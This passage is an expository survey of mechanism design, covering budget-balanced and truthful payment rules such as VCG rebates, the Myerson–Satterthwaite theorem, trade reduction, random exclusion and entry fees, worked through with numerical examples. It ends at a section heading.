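Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, credit Groves and Loeb with discovering that quadratic values like these allow balance. They also give an exact condition for problems in which values vary smoothly with one private number per person. The condition amounts to requiring that differentiating V once with respect to each person's number gives zero everywhere. For the party, V is the squared sum of the three ideal numbers, divided by 6, and differentiating a square three times gives zero. For two hosts, V is the squared sum of their ideal numbers, divided by 4, and differentiating it twice gives one half, not zero. Laffont and Maskin prove that balance is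 never possible in such a problem with two people if each person's report always affects the decision.

The exception holds only if the organiser knows that everyone's value has this shape and the same curvature, so that only the ideal number is private. If the curvature is private instead, and y guests are worth y − θy² to a host with parameter θ, then V is n² divided by four times the sum of the θs. This fraction cannot be written as a sum of terms that each leave out at least one person's θ, so balance is impossible for any number of people. Laffont and Maskin conjectured that the quadratic case was the only nontrivial exception in their setting.

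Some queues can balance the budget for the same reason as the party. Suppose three customers each need an hour at a repair shop, and waiting costs them 9, 6 and 1 per hour. The shop should serve them in that order. In each pair, the customer with the lower cost waits an hour for the other, so the total waiting cost is the sum of the lower cost in each pair, 6 + 1 + 1 = 8. VCG charges the customers 7, 1 and 0, which also add up to 8. If each customer gets back the lower of the other two customers' hourly costs, the rebates are 1, 1 and 6, so the budget balances.

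The first customer still pays a net 6, however, so someone who had already been at the front of the queue would have been better off refusing to take part. Suijs (1996), in *On incentive compatibility and budget balancedness in public decision making*, found the same difficulty in a sequencing problem, where Groves payments could balance the budget but violated voluntary participation.

The budget is also easy to balance if someone in the group has no stake in the decision. V then does not depend on that person's report, so they can receive whatever is left over. The housemates could give the 6 to a fourth housemate who doesn't drive. That balances the household's budget, but the three drivers are no better off than if they had given the money to charity.

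Nath and Sandholm (2019), in *Efficiency and budget balance in general quasi-linear domains*, consider decisions among at least three outcomes, where a person's value for each outcome can lie anywhere within fixed limits. They prove that if a strategyproof mechanism balances its budget exactly, does not use chance, and treats all outcomes alike, it must have a sink, meaning a person whose values it ignores. If everyone has a stake in the decision, the mechanism will therefore sometimes pick the wrong outcome.

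### Trade between two people

All of these results assume truthfulness in dominant strategies. If truthfulness in expectation is enough, expected-externality payments, which charge people for the average effect of their report on the others, make balance and efficiency compatible. But some participants may expect to lose by taking part. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in trade between one buyer and one seller, no mechanism can in general be efficient, truthful in expectation and voluntary for both traders unless an outsider subsidises it. They used the looser form of voluntary participation, which has to hold only on average.

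Krishna and Perry's *Efficient Mechanism Design* (1998) gives a short proof based on the fact that VCG raises more money than any other efficient mechanism with voluntary participation. Let the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c both lie between 0 and 1.

Q(v) is the probability that an honest buyer with value v gets the object. A buyer whose value is higher by a small amount d could send the same report and would gain Q(v) × d more. Honest reporting must give the higher-value buyer at least as much as this, so the expected gains of the two buyers when honest differ by at least Q(v) × d. The lower-value buyer could likewise copy the higher-value one, so the difference is at most Q(v + d) × d. As d shrinks, Q(v + d) approaches Q(v), so a buyer's expected gain rises with v at the rate Q(v).

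In an efficient mechanism, Q(v) is the probability that the seller's cost is below v, whatever the payments. If two efficient mechanisms are both truthful in expectation, the buyer's expected gains under them can therefore differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on v. The same holds for the seller.

Under VCG, a buyer with value 0 and a seller with cost 1 both gain nothing. Voluntary participation means no mechanism can leave them with less, so the constant cannot be negative, and no efficient mechanism can give any trader a lower expected gain than VCG does. All efficient mechanisms create the same value, so none can collect more money on average than VCG. VCG loses v − c on every trade, so every other efficient mechanism must lose at least as much on average.

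If v and c are both uniform between 0 and 1, a buyer with value v trades with probability v and has an expected gain of v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The seller's average gain is also 1/6. Together they must receive 1/3, but efficient trade creates only 1/6, so the subsidy has to be at least as large as the entire expected gain from trade.

The subsidy can be a smaller share of the gain when the buyer is likely to value the object more. If the buyer's value is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula gives a minimum subsidy of about 0.27, against an expected gain of 0.52. If the buyer's value is always above 1, the traders need no subsidy, because they can trade at a price of 1.

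Krishna and Perry also prove that an efficient mechanism can combine exact balance with voluntary participation and truthfulness in expectation if and only if VCG does not run a deficit on average, when each person's VCG payment is set so that the type most reluctant to take part just breaks even. The housemates meet this condition if someone who stays out gets nothing, because VCG then produces a surplus.

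A public project does not qualify if the organiser cannot impose cost shares. Suppose a project costs 1 and is worth 0.8 to each of two people. Their combined value of 1.6 exceeds the cost, but neither person's value does alone, so VCG charges each of them the 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 that the other's value does not cover. The payments total 0.4, which leaves the organiser 0.6 short of the cost.

### What the theorems assume

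Both impossibility results assume that utility is value minus payment and that the mechanism always picks an efficient outcome, but their other assumptions differ. In the table, "Green–Laffont theorem" refers to the impossibility of balancing Groves payments, together with Holmström's result about when Groves payments are the only ones available.

| | Green–Laffont theorem | Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem |
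|---|---|---|
| Participants | Two or more | One buyer and one seller |
| Possible values | A smoothly connected set on which V fails the balance test | Two overlapping intervals, with every value in them possible |
| Beliefs about values | None needed | Independent values with known probabilities |
| Truthfulness | In dominant strategies | In expectation |
| Voluntary participation | Not required | Required on average, for each possible value |
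| Budget | Exact balance for every set of reports | No deficit on average |

The condition on values matters for both theorems. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example with gaps, in which the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, each with probability one half. Trade is worthwhile only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3. A fixed price of 2 achieves it, with both traders honest and no subsidy. If every value in the two ranges has even a small probability density, no mechanism can do this. The traders' values must also be independent. Otherwise a buyer's own value would change what they expect the seller to report, and a buyer who copied the report of a buyer with a different value would not have the same expected payment as that buyer.

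The Green–Laffont theorem rules out only exact budget balance, so it does not apply if the organiser accepts some leftover money. This does not help the two traders, because VCG already collects as much as any efficient and voluntary mechanism can and still runs a deficit. The traders have to skip some worthwhile trades, find a subsidy or make participation compulsory.

Giving up truthful reports does not help the traders either, as long as they respond to the rules in their own best interest. For any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, an organiser could ask the traders for their true values and then carry out the strategies they would have used. If a trader could gain by lying to the organiser, the same deviation would have been profitable in the original procedure, which an equilibrium rules out. This argument, called the revelation principle, extends the theorem to every form of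 bargaining and every rescaled payment rule.

With one buyer and one seller, the Fractional rule gives each trader half the reported surplus, so they trade at the midpoint between the bid and the ask. Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss this rule for uniform values, using an equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found. A seller with cost c asks 2c/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12. If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the ask is about 0.52 and the bid about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though trading would produce a gain of 0.2. They trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4.

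In equilibrium, the midpoint rule still captures 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84 percent. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can do better in equilibrium. The midpoint rule can capture more only if the traders shade their offers less than is in their own interest.

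## Keep truthfulness and pay rebates that ignore the recipient's report

An organiser who gives up exact budget balance can keep both efficiency and truthfulness in dominant strategies. The organiser returns as much of the VCG surplus as possible to the participants and gives up the rest. Cavallo argues for this choice because participants do not have to guess what the others will do, and the organiser can predict what the mechanism will choose.

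The organiser can choose any Groves term, so each person's rebate can depend on the others' reports in any way. It is hard to make the rebates large without ever paying out more than the mechanism collects.

### A share of the smallest possible revenue

Under Cavallo's rule, the organiser ignores a participant's own report when setting their rebate. The organiser finds the lowest VCG revenue that any report from that person could have produced, given everyone else's reports, and pays them 1/n of it, where n is the number of participants. Martin Bailey had proposed a similar rule in 1997, which pays each person 1/n of the revenue the mechanism would have raised without them. The two rules give the same rebates in ordinary auctions, so researchers refer to the Bailey-Cavallo rule.

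In the car example, the other two housemates bid 6 and 1. If the first housemate had bid 0, the second-highest bid would have been 1, the lowest it could be given the other two bids. The first housemate therefore receives a rebate of 1/3.

| Housemate's bid | Others' bids | Smallest possible revenue | Rebate | Gain after the rebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 and 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 9 and 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
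| 1 | 9 and 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The rebates return 2.67 of the 6. Their total can never exceed the revenue, because the reports the organiser considers for each person include the one that person actually made. The smallest possible revenue is therefore at most the actual revenue, so each of the n people receives at most 1/n of the actual revenue.

The housemates now gain 5.67 in total, up from 3 without rebates and slightly more than the 5.33 they would average by drawing lots. But the housemate with value 6 gains only 0.33, compared with an average of 2 from drawing lots.

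Two housemates would get nothing back. If my only rival bids 6, the revenue would have been 0 had I bid 0, so my rebate is 0. *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus* (Moulin, 2007) reports that with two people no rebate rule improves on the plain second-price auction. With values of 9 and 6, the housemates would together gain 3 from the auction, but an average of 7.50 from tossing a coin.

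With n bidders, the amount left over is 2/n times the gap between the second-highest and third-highest bids, so larger groups lose less. In Cavallo's example, four people bid 10, 8, 5 and 4, and the rule returns 6.50 of the 8 collected, or 81 percent. If the third bid had also been 8, the rule would have returned everything.

Under this rule nobody gains by lying alone, but two people can gain by lying together. Suppose the housemates with values 6 and 1 agree to bid 8.90 and 8.80. Neither can raise their own rebate, but each raises the other's. The first housemate still wins and pays 8.90. The second housemate's gain rises from 0.33 to 2.93 and the third's from 2 to 2.97, while the first housemate's falls from 3.33 to 3.03. Bidders can also collude in a plain second-price auction, where a rival may agree to bid low, but the winner then has to reward that rival in some other way. Here both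 colluders are rewarded through the rebates. They risk misjudging the highest bid, in which case one of them ends up with the car.

Rebates also attract people who do not want the car. A fourth person who joined the household's auction and bid 0 would collect a quarter of 6, or 1.50. The rule therefore suits groups with a fixed membership.

### The best guarantee for a single object

The Bailey-Cavallo rule returns the smallest fraction of the revenue, 1 − 2/n, when the third-highest bid is 0. In *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, Guo and Conitzer (2009) found the rule that maximizes this worst-case fraction, and Moulin found the same rule independently.

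With four bidders, the rule pays each person 2/7 of the second-highest bid among the other three, minus 1/7 of the lowest. If the bids in descending order are v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄, the money left over is

(3/7)(v₂ − v₃ + v₄)

This is never negative, because v₂ is at least v₃, and never more than 3/7 of the price v₂, because v₃ is at least v₄. The rule therefore returns at least 4/7 of the revenue, whereas Bailey-Cavallo guarantees only half.

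No rule that treats the four bidders alike can guarantee more, and we can prove this using only bids of 0 and 1. Let tₖ be a bidder's rebate when exactly k of their rivals bid 1. If at most one person bids 1, the revenue is 0, so the rebates must add up to 0, and therefore t₀ and t₁ are both 0. If two or more people bid 1, the revenue is 1.

| Number of people who bid 1 | Total rebates |
|---|---|
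| 2 | 2t₂ |
| 3 | 3t₂ + t₃ |
| 4 | 4t₃ |

Each total must lie between the guaranteed fraction k and 1, so the first row requires t₂ to be at least k/2. Given that, the second row requires t₃ to be at most 1 − 3k/2, and the third requires it to be at least k/4. t₃ can meet both bounds only if k is at most 4/7.

With n bidders, the best rule leaves at most a fraction (n − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) unreturned. Once n is large, this fraction roughly halves with each additional bidder.

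| Group size | Guaranteed return, Bailey-Cavallo | Best possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 57.1% |
| 5 | 60% | 73.3% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 83.9% |
| 8 | 75% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 80% | 98.2% |
| 20 | 90% | 99.996% |

A rule with a better guarantee may still return less for particular bids. For the bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the worst-case rule returns 5, and Bailey-Cavallo returns 6.50. If values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, Bailey-Cavallo also returns more on average with four to six bidders, while the worst-case rule returns more with eight or more. In a lecture with the same title as the paper, Guo (2009) points out that the worst-case rule can return less than necessary, because some other truthful rule always pays every bidder at least as much and sometimes pays more.

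### Several objects, and bundles

Guo and Conitzer measure a rule by the share of the VCG revenue it returns. Moulin argues that revenue can be tiny compared with the value the auction creates, and prefers instead to measure the money burned as a share of that value. The two measures select the same rule when there is one object, but they can select different rules when there are several identical objects, because Moulin's measure reflects the loss caused by voluntary participation.

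Suppose three neighbours share two parking spaces, and a space is worth 10 to each neighbour. VCG charges 10 per space, so the group pays out 20, the full value of the spaces. Moulin proves that when only one member goes without an object, no truthful and efficient mechanism with voluntary participation can rule out such a total loss.

If the neighbours can make participation compulsory, Moulin's best rule pays each of them 3/5 of the lower of the other two bids, minus 1/5 of the higher. That gives everyone 4 in this example and cuts the loss from 20 to 8. But if only one neighbour wants a space and values it at 10, the other two must pay 2 each even though they don't want a space.

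The difference between voluntary and compulsory participation persists in large groups. When there are objects for three quarters of the members, every voluntary rule loses at least two thirds of the value in the worst case, however large the group. With compulsory participation, the best rule for a group of n members loses at most 4/(3√n) of the value, whatever the number of objects.

According to Guo's lecture, the best possible guarantee is zero when people may value a bundle of items at more than the sum of its parts, so plain VCG is already optimal by that standard. *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2008) also notes settings in which the Bailey-Cavallo rule returns nothing.

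For example, one bidder offers 10 for items A and B together, another offers 10 for A alone, and a third bids nothing. The revenue is 10. If the third bidder had offered 10 for B, the two single-item bidders would have won and each would have paid 0, because removing either one would not have raised the total value the others received. The smallest revenue consistent with the first two bids is therefore 0, and so is the third bidder's rebate.

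### Public projects

When a group decides whether to build something for everyone, by contrast, the efficient decision depends on the total of the reports. Suppose the project costs 1, and each of the n members keeps 1/n if the group does not build it. Let s be the total reported value and g the shortfall, which is 1 − s if s is below 1 and 0 otherwise. The highest total value is then s + g.

For exact balance, the Groves terms have to add up to (n − 1)(s + g). If each member's term includes the total of the others' reports, these totals add up to (n − 1)s. To cover the remaining (n − 1)g, each member's term would also have to include (n − 1)g/n. But g depends on the member's own report, so the rule would no longer be truthful.

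In the 2026 paper on public projects, Guo replaces g with an estimate that uses only the reports of people other than the recipient. The organiser substitutes each of these reports in turn for the recipient's and averages the resulting shortfalls.

Suppose four people report 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the true shortfall is 0.1. For the person who reported 0.5, the others' reports add up to 0.4. Replacing that person's report with 0.3, 0.1 and 0 in turn gives shortfalls of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, which average about 0.47. The averages for the other three people are about 0.23, 0.07 and 0. The mean of these four estimates is about 0.19, which is 0.09 too high. The organiser would keep three times that error, or about 0.28.

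The error of the estimate also depends on the unknown total, so the organiser can estimate that error in the same way and correct for it. In the example, this brings the average estimate down from 0.19 to 0.16. The correction has its own error, which the organiser can estimate in turn, and so on.

If the organiser could draw the missing report from all n reports, the error after m rounds would be at most the average report divided by

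Hₘ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

To prove this, Guo writes the shortfall as a combination of waves. Replacing one random report with another multiplies each wave by a factor q between 0 and 1, so m rounds of correction leave (1 − q)ᵐ of it. This remainder is at most −log q / Hₘ, because

Hₘ(1 − q)ᵐ ≤ (1 − q) + (1 − q)²/2 + … + (1 − q)ᵐ/m ≤ −log q

An inequality from complex analysis then shows that the weighted sum of −log q over all the waves is at most the average report.

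Drawing only from the others' reports adds an error of at most 4m2ᵐ/n average reports. The final estimate may be too low, which would create a deficit, so each member also pays a small charge proportional to the total of the others' reports. The members are then certain to keep at least this share of the best possible welfare:

1 − 2(1/Hₘ + 4m2ᵐ/n)

With a suitable number of rounds, the guarantee is 1 − O(1/log log n), so for large n the lost share is at most a constant divided by log log n. The guarantee therefore approaches 1 as the group grows, which settles a question open since 2012. The best earlier guarantee for arbitrary values was (n + 1)/(2n), which tends to one half. Another earlier rule approached 1, but only if all values were fractions with a bounded denominator. When everyone reports 1/n, that rule takes almost three times the best possible welfare from the members.

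The new guarantee improves very slowly as the group grows. Even with the best choice of m, the formula gives a positive guarantee only for groups of more than about 10,300 people, and the guarantee exceeds 50 percent only at about 150 trillion. A guarantee of 90 percent would require a group whose size is a number with more than 80 million digits. For any group that could exist, the older rule has the better proven guarantee. Guo does not know whether the error bounds are tight, so the new mechanism may perform better than the formula suggests.

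### Rules found by computer

For small groups, the best rules have come from automated search. Guo (2023), in *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained neural networks to compute the Groves term for public projects. After each round of training, an exact optimiser searched for the reports on which the current rule performed worst, and Guo used those reports to train the next round. The optimiser can handle only tiny networks, so Guo trained large ones and pruned them.

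The networks guaranteed 2/3 of the best possible welfare for four people and 5/7 for five people. Both figures are within 0.0001 of the theoretical upper limits. Researchers had earlier raised the guarantee for four people from 1/3 to 0.625 by hand and with other kinds of automated search.

The exact optimiser matters because random testing makes a rule look safer than it is. With ten people, the worst result for one of the rules across 10,000 random sets of reports was 0.765, but its true worst case was 0.685.

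*An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write rebate rules as short Python functions so that people can read them. A program scores the rules by how much money they return on average, and the model builds on the best ones. The test case has four bidders and two identical items, with values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the expected VCG revenue is 0.8.

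| Source of the rule | Average amount returned | Share of expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey-Cavallo | 0.494 | 62% |
| Language model | 0.584 | 73% |
| Language model imitating a neural network | 0.592 | 74% |
| Neural network | 0.625 | 78% |

Some of the generated rules would pay out more than the revenue. To prevent this, the program calculates the largest cut that any bid from the recipient could have caused, and always subtracts that amount from the rebate. The corrected rebate depends only on the others' bids and never causes a deficit. Basing the cut on the actual bids would bring back the problem with rescaling, because a bidder could influence the size of the cut.

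These rules are tuned to uniformly distributed values. If the values are distributed differently, the rules may return less money, but bidders still have no reason to lie.

AI also contributed to the 2026 theorem. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, found the method of repeatedly correcting errors and produced a first proof, but people could not read it. Guo then directed a rewrite that took more than twenty passes.

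### Forecasters can balance exactly

In a forecasting contest, the reports affect only the payments, because there is no car to allocate or bridge to build. Ana and Ben's payments would balance if each received their own score minus the other's. For larger groups, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, subtract the average of the other forecasters' scores from each forecaster's own. Each score is then added once in full and subtracted once in equal shares across the other forecasters' payments, so the payments always sum to zero.

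The same idea can divide a fixed prize, which tempted Ana to misreport when the organiser split it in proportion to the scores. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the organiser can pay each of n forecasters

(prize/n) × (1 + own score − average of the others' scores)

No payment is negative, and the payments add up to exactly the prize. In an example with a prize of 100, Ana reports her true belief of 70 percent and Ben reports 50 percent. If the event happens, Ana receives 58 and Ben 42. If it does not, Ana receives 38 and Ben 62. Ana can do no better than report 70 percent, because each additional point of her score raises her payment by the same amount.

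A fixed prize also pays people who know nothing and rewards anyone who enters under several names. Lambert and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, have forecasters put up stakes instead. Each forecaster gets their stake back, plus the stake multiplied by their score minus the stake-weighted average score.

If Ana stakes 3 and Ben stakes 1, the average score is 0.87 when the event happens. Ana scores 0.91, so she gains 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, which Ben loses. When the event does not happen, Ana loses 0.18 to Ben. Nobody can lose more than their stake, and splitting a stake among several accounts with the same forecast gains nothing. Ana's own score is part of the average, but any increase in her score raises the average by less, so she still does best by reporting honestly.

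Both forecasters also have a reason to take part, even though one can win only what the other loses. Ana expects to score 0.79 and expects Ben to score 0.75. Ben expects to score 0.75 and expects Ana to score 0.71. Each therefore expects a profit of 0.03. A forecaster who thought the other was better informed would not expect a profit.

Forecasters can still collude. Suppose a third forecaster joins under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, and Ana and Ben agree to both report 60 percent. Their combined score rises by 0.02 whether or not the event happens, which gives them a sure gain of 0.01 at the third forecaster's expense. The client also loses, because it gets the same forecast twice instead of two separate opinions.

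### Exchanges need a subsidy

Rebates do not help an exchange, because VCG runs a deficit there and leaves nothing to return. Krishna and Perry showed that when traders' values can vary continuously, no other efficient mechanism with voluntary participation collects more money on average. An organiser who insists on truthfulness and efficiency therefore needs outside money, and can only try to keep the amount small.

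Kinoshita, Osogami and Miyaguchi (2024), in *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget*, show how to find the smallest subsidy when the organiser knows a finite list of each participant's possible values. Holmström's theorem does not apply to such lists because there are gaps between the values, and these gaps allow payments that cost the organiser less than VCG payments.

When the seller has a cost of 4 and the buyer has a value of 10, VCG charges the buyer 4 and pays the seller 10. Suppose that values and costs are whole dollars and that the two trade only if the value exceeds the cost. A buyer with a value of 5 would trade and one with a value of 4 would not, so the organiser can charge 5 without giving any buyer a reason to lie. Similarly, the organiser can pay the seller 9, which reduces the deficit from 6 to 4. If values and costs were in whole cents, the prices would be 4.01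 and 9.99, and the deficit would be 5.98.

For more complicated decisions, Kinoshita and colleagues turn the problem into finding the shortest path through a network. Each point in the network is a value the participant might have, and one extra point stands for staying out. The length of the link from one value to another is the most the charge can rise from the first to the second before a participant with the second value would rather report the first. The length of the shortest path from staying out to the reported value is then the highest charge that gives no participant a reason to lie or leave.

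In random tests with 16 participants, this method needed a smaller subsidy than the best version of VCG in 88.3 percent of cases. The tests drew values at random from the whole numbers between −100 and 100 and gave each participant at most 16 possible sets of values, which left wide gaps between them for the method to use. If traders can name any price to the cent, those gaps almost disappear, and an outside backer would still have to cover nearly the whole VCG deficit.

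## Keep truthfulness and balance, and give up some efficient outcomes

An exchange with no outside backer can keep truthful reporting a dominant strategy if it cancels some worthwhile trades. People who favour this compromise treat the budget as a hard limit, and argue that the organiser can cap the loss in efficiency before anyone reports. If participants misreport instead, that loss depends on their guesses about each other's reports.

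### Cancelling the least valuable trade

Suppose four buyers and four sellers each want to trade one unit of the same good. The organiser ranks the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest.

| Rank | Buyer's bid | Seller's ask | Gain from trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 17 | none |

The efficient outcome has three trades and a total gain of 28. All six traders would accept any price from 10 to 12, but setting the price halfway between the third bid and the third ask would give the two traders who submitted them an incentive to misreport. VCG would charge each buyer 10 and pay each seller 12, for a deficit of 6.

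Trade reduction swaps these two prices and cancels the third trade. The first two buyers pay 12 each and the first two sellers receive 10 each. Their trades create a gain of 26, and the organiser keeps 4 of it.

Truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy because each trader's price is their critical value. The first two buyers trade as long as they bid more than 12, and they pay 12. The third buyer would have to bid more than 17 to trade, and would then pay 17 for something worth 12 to them. The third seller would have to ask less than 7, and would then receive 7 for something that costs them 10.

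McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, showed how to avoid some of the cancellations. The organiser first averages the fourth bid and the fourth ask, which belong to the first pair that should not trade. If the average lies between the third ask and the third bid, all three pairs trade at that price. Here the average is 13, which is too high, so the organiser uses trade reduction instead. If the fourth seller had asked 13 instead of 17, the average would have been 11, all three pairs would have traded at that price, and the budget would have balanced.

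No trader gains by lying alone, but a group can gain by coordinating. If the fourth seller has a true cost of 17 but asks 13, each of the six traders gains 1, and they could pay the fourth seller to lie.

When k trades are efficient, the cancelled trade is the least valuable one, so the market loses at most 1/k of the possible gain. In the example, it loses 2 out of 28, or 7 percent, while the limit is one third. With a thousand efficient trades, the limit is 0.1 percent.

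### Who keeps the surplus

This limit counts the organiser's surplus as part of the gain. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, show that the organiser can keep almost all of the gain. Suppose nine buyers value an item at 100, a tenth values it at 99, nine sellers have a cost of 0 and a tenth has a cost of 1. McAfee's rule cancels the tenth trade, charges the other buyers 99 each and pays the other sellers 1 each. The nine trades create a gain of 900 out of a possible 998, but the organiser keeps 882 and the traders share 18.

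Segal-Halevi and colleagues balance the budget exactly by using a single price, the lower of two values: the lowest bid among the efficient trades and the lowest ask outside them. In the order book, these are 12 and 17, so the price is 12. When the bid is the lower of the two, as it is here, the buyer who made it drops out. That leaves three sellers for two buyers, so the organiser excludes one seller by lottery. The lottery is necessary because, if the organiser always excluded the seller with the highest ask, the third seller would ask less than 7 to get a place and sell at 12.

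The traders gain 23 on average, compared with the 22 they keep under McAfee's rule. The lottery sometimes excludes a cheaper seller, so the total gain falls from 26 to 23. The guarantee is still 1 − 1/k, but only on average over the lottery. In the market with ten pairs, the single price is 99, so nearly all the money that went to the organiser now goes to the sellers. A mirror-image rule uses the lowest market-clearing price and favours the buyers.

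In simulations reported in *Strongly Budget Balanced Auctions for Multi-Sided Markets* (2019), McAfee's rule reached the efficient outcome in about half of all cases and produced a larger total gain than exactly balanced auctions. But the traders kept more under exact balance in all but the smallest markets. *MUDA* (2017) extends exact balance and dominant-strategy truthfulness to traders who buy or sell several units, and its gain approaches the optimum as the market grows.

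### Ignoring one participant

A group that shares an object can balance its budget by leaving one member out of the decision. In a mechanism that Green and Laffont described in 1979, the group picks this member at random, holds a second-price auction among the others and gives the proceeds to the member it left out.

For the three housemates with values of 9, 6 and 1, the lot has three possible results.

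| Ignored housemate | Who gets the car | Price, paid to the ignored housemate |
|---|---|---|
| Value 9 | Value 6 | 1 |
| Value 6 | Value 9 | 1 |
| Value 1 | Value 9 | 6 |

The car is worth 8 on average to whoever gets it, and no money leaves the house. The housemates' average gains are 4, 2 and 2. Under the Bailey-Cavallo rebates they gained 3.33, 0.33 and 2, so nobody does worse on average, even though a third of the time the car goes to a housemate who doesn't value it most.

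Truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy no matter who is drawn to be ignored. That person's report has no effect, and the others take part in an ordinary second-price auction whose proceeds go to someone outside the auction.

Faltings (2006) extended the method to group decisions of any kind in *A Budget-balanced, Incentive-compatible Scheme for Social Choice*. In an example about airport slots, the method leaves out one of four airlines at random. The airlines' expected total gain is 15, compared with 18 in the best case and 12 if they buy the slots at auction and lose the money.

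Guo, Naroditskiy and colleagues prove in *Budget-Balanced and Nearly Efficient Randomized Mechanisms* that the method keeps at least (n − 1)/n of the highest total value on average, if no outcome has a negative value for anyone. When the group ignores one person, it picks the best outcome for the others, who get at least as much value as they would from the efficient outcome. Adding this up over all n choices of the ignored person counts each person's value from the efficient outcome n − 1 times, and dividing by n gives the result.

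The lottery treats people unequally after the draw, so Guo and colleagues also analyse a version that averages the payments. The housemate with value 9 always pays 2 and the one with value 1 always receives 2, but the person ignored in allocating the car is still drawn at random. The first housemate may therefore pay 2 and get no car. In this version honesty is best only on average over the draw, though this still holds whatever a housemate believes about the others.

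For a single object, larger groups can do better than ignoring one person. Mishra and Sharma (2016), in *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms*, study rules in which each person's chance of winning depends only on the rank of their bid. Let π₁ be the highest bidder's chance, π₂ the next bidder's, and so on. Treating equal bidders alike, such a rule can be truthful in dominant strategies and exactly balanced only if these chances satisfy an equation. For three people it is

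π₁ − 2π₂ + π₃ = 0

The chances cannot add up to more than 1, so π₁ is at most 2/3. Ignoring one person at random already achieves this. With nine or more people, spreading the remaining chance over several bidders allows a higher π₁. With ten people, the best rule of this kind gives the object to the highest bidder with probability 57/60, or 95 percent, and to each of the next three with probability 1/60. Ignoring one person at random would give it to the highest bidder 90 percent of the time. With 14 people, the best rule gives it to the highest bidder more than 99 percent of the time.

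### When someone has to be ignored

Nath and Sandholm proved that if a mechanism is strategyproof and exactly balanced, treats three or more outcomes alike, and does not use chance, it must ignore at least one person's values. The proof starts from an earlier result that such a mechanism must choose the outcome with the highest weighted sum of values. If everyone's weight is positive, the budget fails to balance for some set of reports, much as it does with Groves payments, so at least one person's weight must be zero.

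They also show how much value this can lose. Suppose some friends are choosing a film, and each film is worth between −5 and 5 dollars to each of them. They ignore one friend and choose the film that is best for the others. The others' combined value is at least as high as under the efficient choice, so the group as a whole loses no more than the ignored friend does, which is less than 10 dollars. Ignoring two friends could lose the group almost 20 dollars. The limit for ignoring one friend is 10 dollars whatever the size of the group, so the average loss among n friends is at most 10/n dollars per person. No mechanism that meets the theorem's conditions can guarantee a smaller loss.

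The ignored friend receives the others' payments, but these may not make up for watching a film they hate. Voluntary participation can therefore fail when outcomes have negative values.

If the organiser counts both lost value and unbalanced money as losses, burning some money does not make the worst-case loss per person shrink faster than 1/n in this general setting. In single-object auctions, by contrast, the best rebate rule roughly halves the unreturned fraction with each additional bidder.

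Choosing the ignored person at random halves the worst-case loss when there are two outcomes and an even number of people, but it does not improve the guarantee when there are more outcomes than people. Other randomised mechanisms might do better. For two people and two outcomes, Nath and Sandholm used a computer to search for the smallest worst-case loss that any randomised mechanism could achieve. Ignoring one person at random can lose half the range of one person's values, while the lower limit they computed was a little above a fifth of that range. They did not find a mechanism that reaches this limit.

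They also tested random exclusion on ratings of films and online jokes, with groups of 10 to 210 people. The average loss was 5 to 100 times smaller than the worst case, and the advantage grew with group size because one person's opinion rarely changes a large group's choice. The test treated star ratings as amounts of money and filled in missing ratings at random, so it is better evidence of how often a single person affects the choice than of actual losses in dollars.

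### Charging an entry fee

*The Modified Vickrey Double Auction* (Yoon, 2001) covers the VCG deficit with entry fees and carries out every efficient trade among the traders who enter. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for them because their reports do not affect the fee. Efficiency is lost when traders stay out because they expect to gain less than the fee. Whether traders enter depends on their beliefs about the other traders, and the organiser has to know the distributions of values to set the fee. The fees cover the deficit only on average.

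A fee can sometimes cover the deficit without turning anyone away. Suppose there are five sellers with costs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and two buyers with values of at least 0.5. A buyer with a value of 0.5 expects to gain 0.1875 from taking part. The expected deficit is at most 0.1667 per buyer, so charging each buyer a fee between these two figures covers it, and everyone still enters.

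If buyers' values and sellers' costs have the same range, some loss is unavoidable. Yoon compares the two approaches for values and costs that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and counts only the gains forgone from missed trades as losses.

| Traders on each side | Gain lost under McAfee's rule | Gain lost with entry fees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.7% | 11.9% |
| 5 | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
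| 50 | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 0.03% |

Entry fees do better in small markets and slightly worse in large ones. McAfee's rule needs no information about the distributions and never runs a deficit.

### How much of the gain a balanced market can secure

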